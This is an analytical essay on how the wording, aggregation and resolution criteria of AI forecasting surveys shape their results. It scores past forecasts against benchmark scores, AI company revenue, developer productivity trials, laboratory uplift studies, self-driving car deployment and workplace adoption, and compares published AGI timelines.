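AI Impacts also varies the form of the answer. Some respondents estimate how many years until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Others give the chance that it will exist within a stated number of years, such as 10 or 20. A person with a settled view would give answers that fit the same probability curve in either form.

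In 2016, researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depended on the wording of the question. Among respondents asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, the median answer was 40 years away. Among those asked how likely HLMI was within 40 years, the median answer was 30%.

The two changes in wording can also combine. Respondents who answered in years gave a 50% chance that every task would be automated within 40 years, and every occupation within 90. Among those who answered in probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for every task and 0.01% for every occupation.

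Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing can move a forecast date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The HLMI date moved by about as much, 13 years, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That move is still evidence that opinion changed, because both surveys used nearly identical questions. But two surveys with different wordings could differ by a similar amount even if nobody's opinion had changed.

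The most likely explanation is that most respondents have no settled forecast in mind and work out an answer on the spot, using whatever the question provides. If so, an ESPAI date reflects the questionnaire as well as the respondents' opinions.

Wording doesn't always matter this much. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 survey had four versions of a question about human extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI. The median answer was 5% on three versions and 10% on the other. This agreement makes it unlikely that one odd phrase produced the result, but it is weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate, since people without a firm view may choose 5% for anything that seems unlikely but possible.

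### From thousands of answers to one date

Each respondent gives only three points on a curve, so AI Impacts estimates the rest by fitting a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to each person's answers. It then combines these curves. The headline date is the year the combined curve reaches 50%.

When researchers disagree, the group forecast depends on how an analyst combines their answers. Suppose three researchers give high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 90%, 20% and 10% chance of existing by a certain year. The mean is 40% and the median is 20%, so the analyst could honestly report either as the group's view.

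In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the survey, pooling the answers about tasks with those about occupations, and obtained a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. AI Impacts' figure for HLMI alone was a 50% chance by 2047. Including occupations probably explains most of the difference, but the choice of curves and how they were combined may also contribute.

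The size of a change in these forecasts also depends on whether it is measured by the remaining wait or by the predicted date. AI Impacts initially reported a date of 2059 for HLMI from the 2022 survey and described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. But six years had passed between the surveys, so the predicted date was only two years earlier.

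### How the survey's milestones fared

Nobody can score the HLMI dates yet, but the 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and some of those dates have passed. The researchers expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT could do this when OpenAI released it in late 2022. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, by about 2050. By 2026, AI was solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The researchers were too optimistic about robots, which they expected to fold laundry as well as a shop worker by about 2022.

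PatrickL (2023) judged in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* that ten of the milestones had happened by early 2023. The surveyed researchers' forecasts implied about nine. The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. The score would have worsened to 0.26 if every date had been later by a factor of 1.5, and to 0.29 if every date had been sooner by the same factor.

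The researchers predicted the overall pace well but were poor at predicting which milestones would happen. If 10 of 32 milestones happen, someone who gives each a 31% chance scores 0.31 × 0.69, or about 0.21. The researchers therefore did about as well as someone who knew how many milestones would happen but not which ones. Nobody knew that number in 2016, so matching this baseline still took some knowledge.

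PatrickL's grading includes milestones that had not happened, so it avoids the bias of counting only those that arrived early. But some verdicts were subjective, and the grading came just before OpenAI released GPT-4, so it doesn't cover the later acceleration. The researchers' forecast in the 2024 survey for solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was far too late.

The milestones also moved much less than the general dates. Grace and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2023, the average milestone moved only one year earlier, while HLMI moved 13 years earlier and full automation 48. This is partly because a date decades away has more room to move. Still, a survey's AGI date can change a lot while researchers' expectations for the next few years barely change. Anyone who uses the record on milestones to judge the HLMI date is therefore assuming a connection between the two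 that respondents' answers support only weakly.

### Intervals that cannot all be right

When forecasters answer with ranges, we can partly test their calibration before anyone knows the outcome. Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning researcher, asked readers of his website questions about the future of AI and had them answer with 90% intervals, meaning ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. Carlini found the intervals so narrow and so scattered that many had to be wrong.

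Suppose ten people each give a 90% interval for the best score on some test next year. If no score lies inside more than six of the ten intervals, at least four people will be wrong whatever the result.

That alone doesn't prove overconfidence, because well-calibrated people can all miss the same surprising result. But over many questions, only about one in ten of their intervals should miss. If, on question after question, 40% of the intervals must miss whatever the answer turns out to be, the group is overconfident, and a reader can know this years before the questions resolve.

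The test can detect overconfidence but can't rule it out. Ten people who all give the same narrow range pass it, although they may all be wrong. A form that doesn't accept wide ranges, like Hypermind's, can also make forecasters look more certain than they are.

The stated confidence level also matters. Two of LEAP's ranges can fail to overlap and still be consistent with good calibration, because each range is meant to contain the result only half the time. If 90% ranges repeatedly failed to overlap, that would mean the forecasts were poorly calibrated.

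### How a question gets its answer

A forecaster also has to predict how someone will settle the question. Questions about benchmark scores leave the least room for argument, but the answer can still depend on a one-day delay in publication or on which version of the test people use. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and many have leaked into training data. A question about a benchmark score five years ahead may therefore still be easy to settle when the score no longer measures anything of interest.

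Metaculus tries to capture general ability with a bundle of tests. Its "weakly general" AI has to do four things as a single system:

- pass a Turing test (persuade judges that it is human) of the kind used in the Loebner Prize, a contest that has since ended
- get at least 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions exam
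- explore every room of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within a limited playing time

The stronger "general AI" question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, assemble a complicated model car, and do very well on exam and programming questions. These harder tests help explain why its median date is about three years later than the weaker question's.

A question that bundles several tests resolves only when a system has passed all of them. If a system has an 80% chance of passing each of four tests by 2030, and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If they all depend on the same progress, the chance could be as high as 80%. The date also depends on whether anyone tries. The pronoun and mathematics tests are easy for today's models, but a company gains little by having its best model play a game from 1984. The stronger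 question is partly a forecast about robots because it includes the model car. However, Sarma and colleagues report that timelines on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five even with robotics in the criteria.

Another solution is to let one person decide. The XPT's main AGI question resolves according to whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. A thoughtful judge can recognise general ability that no list of tests covered. But the forecaster has to predict Bostrom's standards, which may change, and whether he will say anything publicly. Bostrom was born in 1973, so a forecast for the end of the century also needs a rule for replacing him.

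In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panellists will agree that AGI exists. A vote depends less on one person's opinions, but the result can change because the membership changes or because members influence each other. The panel would also have to keep running, possibly until 2100, and when the institute launched LEAP, it planned monthly surveys only through 2028.

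### A vote share reported as a probability

Voting caused a reporting error in LEAP's early results. The institute had described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cancer cures. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. The moderate scenario falls between these two.

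The institute then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the general level of progress. In November 2025 it announced that the average expert gave a 23% chance to the rapid scenario and a 28% chance to the slow one.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the figures were not the probabilities of the scenarios happening. A scenario can be the closest of three without coming true, since AI might outcompete every software engineer and still write bad novels. Respondents had also predicted a share of votes, and a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote doesn't have a 55% chance of winning.

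Three people could all answer "23%" while holding very different views about how likely the rapid scenario is to win the most votes:

| What the forecaster believes | Expected share choosing "rapid" | Chance that "rapid" wins |
|---|---|---|
| The panel will certainly split, with 23% choosing "rapid" | 23% | 0% |
| There is a 10% chance that 90% choose "rapid"; otherwise 15% do | about 23% | 10% |
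| There is a 23% chance that everyone chooses "rapid"; otherwise nobody does | 23% | 23% |

Nobody can calculate the probabilities from the published shares. The institute agreed to fix the wording about the best match, and by 21 November it had also rewritten the result as a prediction about votes. It now says the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. An automatic summary beneath the announcement still described the 23% as a probability.

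The later AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. The answer is still a forecast of the panel's opinion, but readers can score it as a probability.

### Which wordings are better calibrated

Very little evidence shows which wording produces better AI forecasts. In experiments in the 1990s, mostly with general-knowledge questions, the psychologist Peter Juslin and colleagues found that people are more overconfident when they produce an interval themselves than when they judge the probability that a given interval contains the right answer. That favours asking people for the chance of AGI by a stated year over asking for the years by which they think AGI has a 10% and a 90% chance of arriving.

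Asking for a probability tends to produce later dates, and most forecasters have expected benchmark progress to come later than it did. Recent AI results therefore favour the wording that produces earlier dates, at least for the middle of the forecast. But that wording may just have happened to push people in the right direction during a period of fast progress. In PatrickL's grading of the years before progress sped up, moving all the dates earlier or later made them less accurate.

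The ESPAI milestones could provide a direct test, because AI Impacts used both forms of answer for them. An analyst could score the two groups separately on every milestone whose outcome is now clear. PatrickL's grading did not compare them. We can't yet test "every task" against "every occupation", or a verdict by Bostrom against a vote by LEAP, because none of these questions has resolved.

Precise criteria make a forecast easier to score, but don't necessarily make it better calibrated. Epoch AI could grade the 2025 AI Digest survey because the survey asked people to predict published figures as of a fixed date. The Hypermind questions were just as precise, but the forecasts were far off.

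### A checklist for reading a question

LEAP's AGI question is a useful example because its criteria are unusually detailed:

| What to check | LEAP's AGI question |
|---|---|
| What must AI be able to do? | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Does it have to be in use? | It must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour, but nobody has to adopt it |
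| Who decides? | More than half of LEAP panellists |
| Will they be there to decide? | Uncertain, since the question runs to 2100 |
| What kind of number did people give? | A probability that the panel will agree before 2100, then a year |
| Does the answer assume anything? | The year assumes that the panel does agree before 2100 |
| Does the summary match the question? | Not entirely |

A footnote in the institute's summary describes AGI as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks, a higher standard than the 90th percentile in the main text. The summary's heading also gives the experts' median date as 2050 but omits the condition that the panel agrees at all. The median expert put the chance of agreement at 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. Based on the experts' other answers, the overall chance reaches 50% around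 2057. Both figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

LEAP and ESPAI also word their questions differently. LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work and allows AI to fail at some tasks and cost more than a person, while ESPAI's HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. LEAP's AGI should therefore arrive sooner, but its experts' date is three years later than the 2023 ESPAI date for HLMI, even before allowing for the chance that it never arrives. Either LEAP's experts are much more cautious than the three-year gap suggests, or many respondents paid little attention to the criteria.

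## Benchmark scores compared with revenue, use and risk

Most of the AI forecasts scored so far are about benchmark results, but definitions of AGI are mostly about work. A good record of predicting benchmarks makes AGI forecasts more credible only if forecasters make similar errors when predicting what AI does outside tests. Many people think the errors differ, because AI's abilities arrive quickly while its effects arrive slowly.

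### The 2025 AI Digest survey

The most direct comparison comes from a survey about both kinds of quantity, which the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025 and Epoch AI analysed. The 421 respondents chose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on X or in AI Digest's newsletter, so they don't represent AI researchers or the public. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

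Five questions covered benchmarks related to AI research. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, where a score of 1 matches a strong human solution. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld uses everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

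| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
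| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. On average, 81% of the forecast ranges contained the result, almost exactly the intended share, although only about a third of respondents gave ranges. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the 86% may refer to the older result.

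Measured in log-odds, forecasters expected about twice the actual progress on SWE-bench and about half the actual progress on Cybench. Several expected the SWE-bench score to reach saturation quickly, but it stopped short. Some thought companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. About a third of respondents answered before OpenAI announced o3, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their median was roughly 30% too low, while the median of those who answered afterwards was roughly 10% too high. Different organizations also measured the starting and final scores. The starting score came from OpenAI's own test of o3, and the final one came from Epoch AI, whose best result for o3 was 18.7%.

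Some of the other results are approximate too. The RE-Bench score covers five of the seven problems and one company's model, so a better system may have gone untested. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecasts and the result refer to somewhat different tests.

### Revenue and public concern

Forecasters missed by much more on revenue. Annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was nearly double the median forecast. Even Cotra, who finished third in the survey, predicted only about $17 billion, as she reports on Planned Obsolescence.

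The survey itself caused part of this error. Its starting value of $4.7 billion used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting value. The outdated figure therefore accounts for about half of the miss in proportional terms, and the rest is because revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Some respondents may also have confused annualised revenue with revenue for the whole year, but Epoch AI found only two clear cases among 33 written explanations.

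The forecast for public concern was about three times too high. Many respondents seem to have picked a round number such as 1% or 2%, and a few expected job losses or safety fears to push the figure above 5%. This poll counts only people who name technology as the most important problem, so it could miss a large rise in milder concern.

### Risk levels that a company sets

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The company adopted a framework in 2023 for rating its models' risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas.

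| Risk area | Change in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None |

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, so nobody could resolve that question. The other three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to establish anything about calibration. Using a company's classification as an outcome has a weakness, because respondents had to forecast how OpenAI would judge the models and whether the categories would still exist, as well as how dangerous the models would become.

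Epoch AI attributes the 30% forecast mainly to respondents underestimating how much AI could help non-experts in biology. A "high" rating means OpenAI judged its models capable of giving such help. The rating is much weaker evidence that people given a model can do more in a laboratory, which researchers have tested separately.

### The 2026 round

The organisers repeated the survey for 2026, asking about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. The survey closed on 25 January. They do not appear to have published the median forecasts, but some individual forecasts for 2026 are available.

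In January, Cotra predicted that the same three companies would have combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December 2026, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. By July, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion without xAI. Superforecasters had expected those two companies to reach $90 billion by the end of the year. Todd's median for leading AI companies was $225 billion, which he thinks may prove too high. Most forecasters therefore seem to have underestimated revenue for a second year, even though they knew how far it had exceeded expectations in the first.

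### Developers who expected to work faster

Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, but not how much it helps them. To measure that, METR had experienced software developers list real tasks, then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each one. Because the tasks were listed before the coin flip, AI could not change what counted as one task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 16 developers and 246 tasks.

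Economists and machine-learning experts predicted the result after reading a detailed description of the study. The table converts each percentage into the time needed for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source | Change in time with AI | Time for a 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
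| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The experts' forecasts were off by a factor of nearly two, and in the wrong direction. The developers did not notice the slowdown, even afterwards. Its size is uncertain, with a 95% range of 2% to 39% more time, but the 38% saving that the experts forecast is far outside that range.

This result applies to developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects had over a million lines of code and strict standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used the main AI tool before. Developers this familiar with a project have the least to gain from an assistant that lacks context about it. The experts knew all this when they made their forecasts, but they may have relied on earlier experiments in which AI saved a lot of time on simple, self-contained tasks.

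METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) found that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The uncertainty ranges for both groups include no effect, and the range for returning developers runs from 38% less time to 9% more. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of participants withheld tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. So the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were the most likely to be missing.

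Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's impressions. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much AI increased the value of their work. The median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording, while the median answer for speed was 3 times. The value of people's work can increase less than their speed if AI leads them to do tasks that were not worth doing before.

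METR has reasons to distrust even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. It also examined seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, although METR's trial had measured a slowdown in that period. The two groups did different work, so the results don't contradict each other, but the trial showed that people can be wrong even about the direction of the effect.

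By 2026 the gains may have exceeded the 2025 forecasts, at least inside AI companies. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree, and no experiment has confirmed the estimate. The experts had forecast a time saving of 38%, which is equivalent to working 1.6 times as fast, so if Kwa is right, their forecast was too early rather than too high for this group.

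### Biology on a test and in a laboratory

Biosecurity experts have underestimated AI on a test and overestimated it in a laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. They predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what went wrong in an experiment. The median respondent thought this would happen after 2030, according to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

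The experts' median estimate of the chance that people would cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% a year if AI matched the top team on the test.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) then tested whether such abilities help beginners in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025 with their biological safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants the methods or told them which materials to use.

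Of the 77 people with AI, four (5.2%) completed all three core tasks. Of the 76 without it, five (6.6%) did. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict these figures:

| Source | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
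| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The superforecasters did best here, unlike on AI benchmarks in the XPT, but the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

The result is stronger evidence against the forecasts of how many people would succeed than against the forecasts of how much AI would help. A 27% success rate would have meant about 21 successes with AI, and there were four. But with only nine successes in the whole trial, the 95% range for the effect of AI runs from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the success rate, which is inside that range. The virologists' medians imply that AI would increase it by a third. The virologists'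 larger error was overestimating beginners, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the techniques are to learn.

The results also suggested a modest benefit from AI. People with AI got further through most of the procedures, and 69% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of those without it. A combined analysis estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6.

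Bad advice from the models may partly explain the gap between the test and the laboratory. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. The 2026 models gave more accurate advice. Beginners may also lack skills that text can't teach, or may have used the models badly. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), notes that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, though images might have helped the models to spot mistakes.

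Results on computer-based tasks suggest that physical work is a large part of the difficulty. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The problems came from several biology benchmarks, but people worked through them with the AI's help, for up to 13 hours on the longest. AI's benefit therefore doesn't always disappear when people are involved.

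After seeing the trial's result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These figures imply little improvement over the last measured value. If wrong advice was the main obstacle, the success rate should rise more than that, since newer models give better advice.

The forecasters' views of the wider danger changed little. They put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at about 0.3% before learning the result and 0.2% afterwards. Their first answer came after o3 had matched the virologists, which the earlier experts had said would raise the risk to 1.5%. The two groups were mostly different people answering slightly different questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. Still, a forecast that the risk will be five times as high if AI can do something may not predict what forecasters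 will think once AI can do it.

### Self-driving cars

The best-known AI forecasts that set too early a date were about self-driving cars. In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. If one service in one area counts, Brin's five-year forecast was about three years too early. Musk's was much further off. Tesla began offering rides in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car, and even Waymo had only about 2,500 cars in late 2025.

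The sceptics have since made errors too. Rodney Brooks forecast in 2018 that no major American city would have a comparable driverless service before 2032, and on a plain reading that forecast has failed. A forecaster could therefore have expected the first good service too late while also expecting the number of cars to grow much faster than it did. Popular forecasts about self-driving rarely separated these two questions.

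A robotaxi company has to build cars, maintain them and get permission to operate in each city, while an AI company can sell a new model in most of the world on the day it's ready. Physical construction also slowed the climate technologies that the XPT's experts were too optimistic about. So forecasts about robots and other machines should allow a longer delay between first success and wide use than forecasts about software.

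### AI at work and in the economy

LEAP's experts forecast that people would use generative AI in 4% of all American working hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction-market page that quotes the panel. Todd puts the actual 2025 share at 5.7%.

This was an underestimate, though a small one in percentage points. It also amounted to predicting no growth. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which reports a quarterly survey of American workers, puts the share at 4.1% as early as the third quarter of 2024. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 6.3%. Extending the growth between those dates gives a rough check on the later forecasts:

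| Forecast or trend | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 8% | 18% |
| Same number of percentage points each quarter | 8% | 12% |
| Same percentage growth each quarter | 9% | 19% |

The experts' forecast for 2027 is on track on either assumption. Their 2030 forecast requires use to keep growing by a similar percentage each year, which becomes harder as the share rises. These forecasts look much better than the same panel's forecasts for FrontierMath, which AI passed more than four years early.

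The time that workers say AI saves them has grown more slowly than their use of it. The share of working hours that they think AI saves rose 38%, from 1.6% to 2.2%, while the share of hours in which they use AI rose 54%. These are workers' own estimates, so they may be as unreliable as the developers' were.

The number of people who use AI has risen quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Among employed Americans, 39% used it for work in a given week in mid-2026. The number of users is a poor measure of how much work has changed, because it can include both people who ask one question a week and people who use AI all day.

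Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd notes that there hasn't been one. They were right, but this was an easy forecast, because a prediction of no change would have done equally well. The harder forecasts can't be checked yet. The median forecast on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is that total American employment will be 1% higher in 2027, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035.

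Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 accurate forecasters. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that all three groups expected AI to be far more capable by 2030. A forecast of economic growth from AI depends on predictions of both what AI will be able to do and how quickly people will use it, so a correct growth forecast may be the result of errors in those two predictions cancelling out.

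### Whether adoption is slow

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that AI models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports this, with revenue as a possible exception.

Revenue was almost twice what respondents to the survey forecast, even though they were unusually optimistic about AI. If adoption is measured by customer spending, it was faster than they expected, while progress on benchmarks was about as fast as they expected. "Capability fast, adoption slow" therefore does not hold as a general rule about AI.

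It does better if adoption means use across the whole economy. The three companies' revenue grew 4.8 times in 2025, but the share of American working hours involving AI grew by only about 40% between late 2024 and the end of 2025. Revenue can grow faster than that share because it comes from customers worldwide, and a small group of heavy users can account for much of it. Anthropic's coding tool alone was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

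Revenue also started from almost nothing. The $30.4 billion at the end of 2025 was about 0.1% of the American economy, so it could double or triple without noticeably changing GDP. Forecasters could therefore be badly wrong about revenue and still be right about economic growth and jobs.

Revenue can also be high for a while without an equally large benefit. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and people with that impression would gladly pay for it. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain several years of rapid revenue growth, since companies can eventually compare what they spend with what they get.

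Forecasters clearly overestimated how much AI would help experienced developers in a trial, how well beginners would do in a laboratory trial, how concerned the public would be, and how far self-driving cars would spread. They underestimated revenue, scores on some benchmarks and, by a smaller margin, the use of AI at work. But the two trials tested models from 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Forecasters who still expect little practical help because of those trials could repeat the mistake of the revenue forecasters, who started from an outdated number.

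The AI Futures Project now uses revenue and how much AI speeds up research, along with METR time horizons, to estimate its timelines. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the most weight to the speedup, partly because the speedup that would correspond to fully automated coding is clearer than the revenue that would. But the speedup is the hardest of the three to measure, because researchers now struggle to find developers willing to work without AI in experiments.

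## Applying a short-horizon record to an AI timeline

Most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks and in mathematics, and how much money it would earn. Some readers conclude that AGI will probably also arrive sooner than forecasters say. The strength of that inference depends partly on which published timeline the reader starts from, because current ones differ by more than twenty years.

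### Timelines in late 2026

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | Median 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065 | The panel agrees before 2100, to which the median expert gives 80% |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047 | The same, also at 80% |
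| Metaculus users, late 2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including a two-hour Turing test and assembling a model car | Median April 2030 | None |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | The same |

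The LEAP figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, and the Metaculus date comes from *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the forecasts for 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and they call their first milestone a superhuman AI researcher.

The forecasts differ partly because they define their milestones differently. An AI that can take over AI research doesn't need to be good at law or accounting, so it should arrive before one that can do all office work. But the forecasts are far apart even for LEAP's milestone and the AI Futures Project's second one, which are similar. LEAP's experts gave roughly a 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 25%), while the AI Futures Project gives 35–65% before 2028.

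LEAP's survey closed in May, before OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem and before METR published its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. The panel might well give earlier dates today, but that probably wouldn't close the whole gap. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different timelines.

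### The argument for shortening them

The argument is that forecasters underestimated AI progress, and that whatever caused this error also makes their timelines too long. If both premises are true, readers should move the timelines earlier.

The argument is plausible because a timeline usually combines an estimate of how fast AI is improving with an estimate of how far it still has to go, and the short-horizon record is direct evidence about the speed. Someone who underestimates the speed will predict too late a date, unless an error about the distance offsets the mistake.

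Todd makes the best case for the first premise. Todd's forecasts for LEAP were more optimistic than most, and of the five reviewed in October 2026, three were within the stated range and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. But the premise doesn't always hold. The 2025 AI Digest survey was about right on benchmarks as a whole. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasts on the 2021–2023 Metaculus questions were not optimistic enough about benchmarks but too optimistic about computing power and the number of papers. Forecasters also expected too much from self-driving cars and from beginners using AI in a laboratory.

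Even within software, the surprises are concentrated in tasks that are cheap and easy to check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster corrects an earlier expectation that the time horizon on these tasks would be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. It now seems to be about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100 times. On randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, the time horizon looks two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that gap doesn't seem to be growing quickly.

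A more accurate first premise is therefore that forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve at work with checkable answers, and how much customers would pay for it. This still matters for timelines, particularly forecasts of when AI will automate AI research, much of which is programming. It matters less for forecasts that define the milestone to include assembling a model car.

### Whether accurate forecasters have shorter timelines

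If the same error affects both short-range forecasts and AI timelines, people who did well on short-range forecasts should tend to have different timelines from people who did badly. Nobody has tested this over decades, but two surveys provide partial tests.

The Forecasting Research Institute divided XPT participants into quarters by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various threats to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run assessments are most credible.

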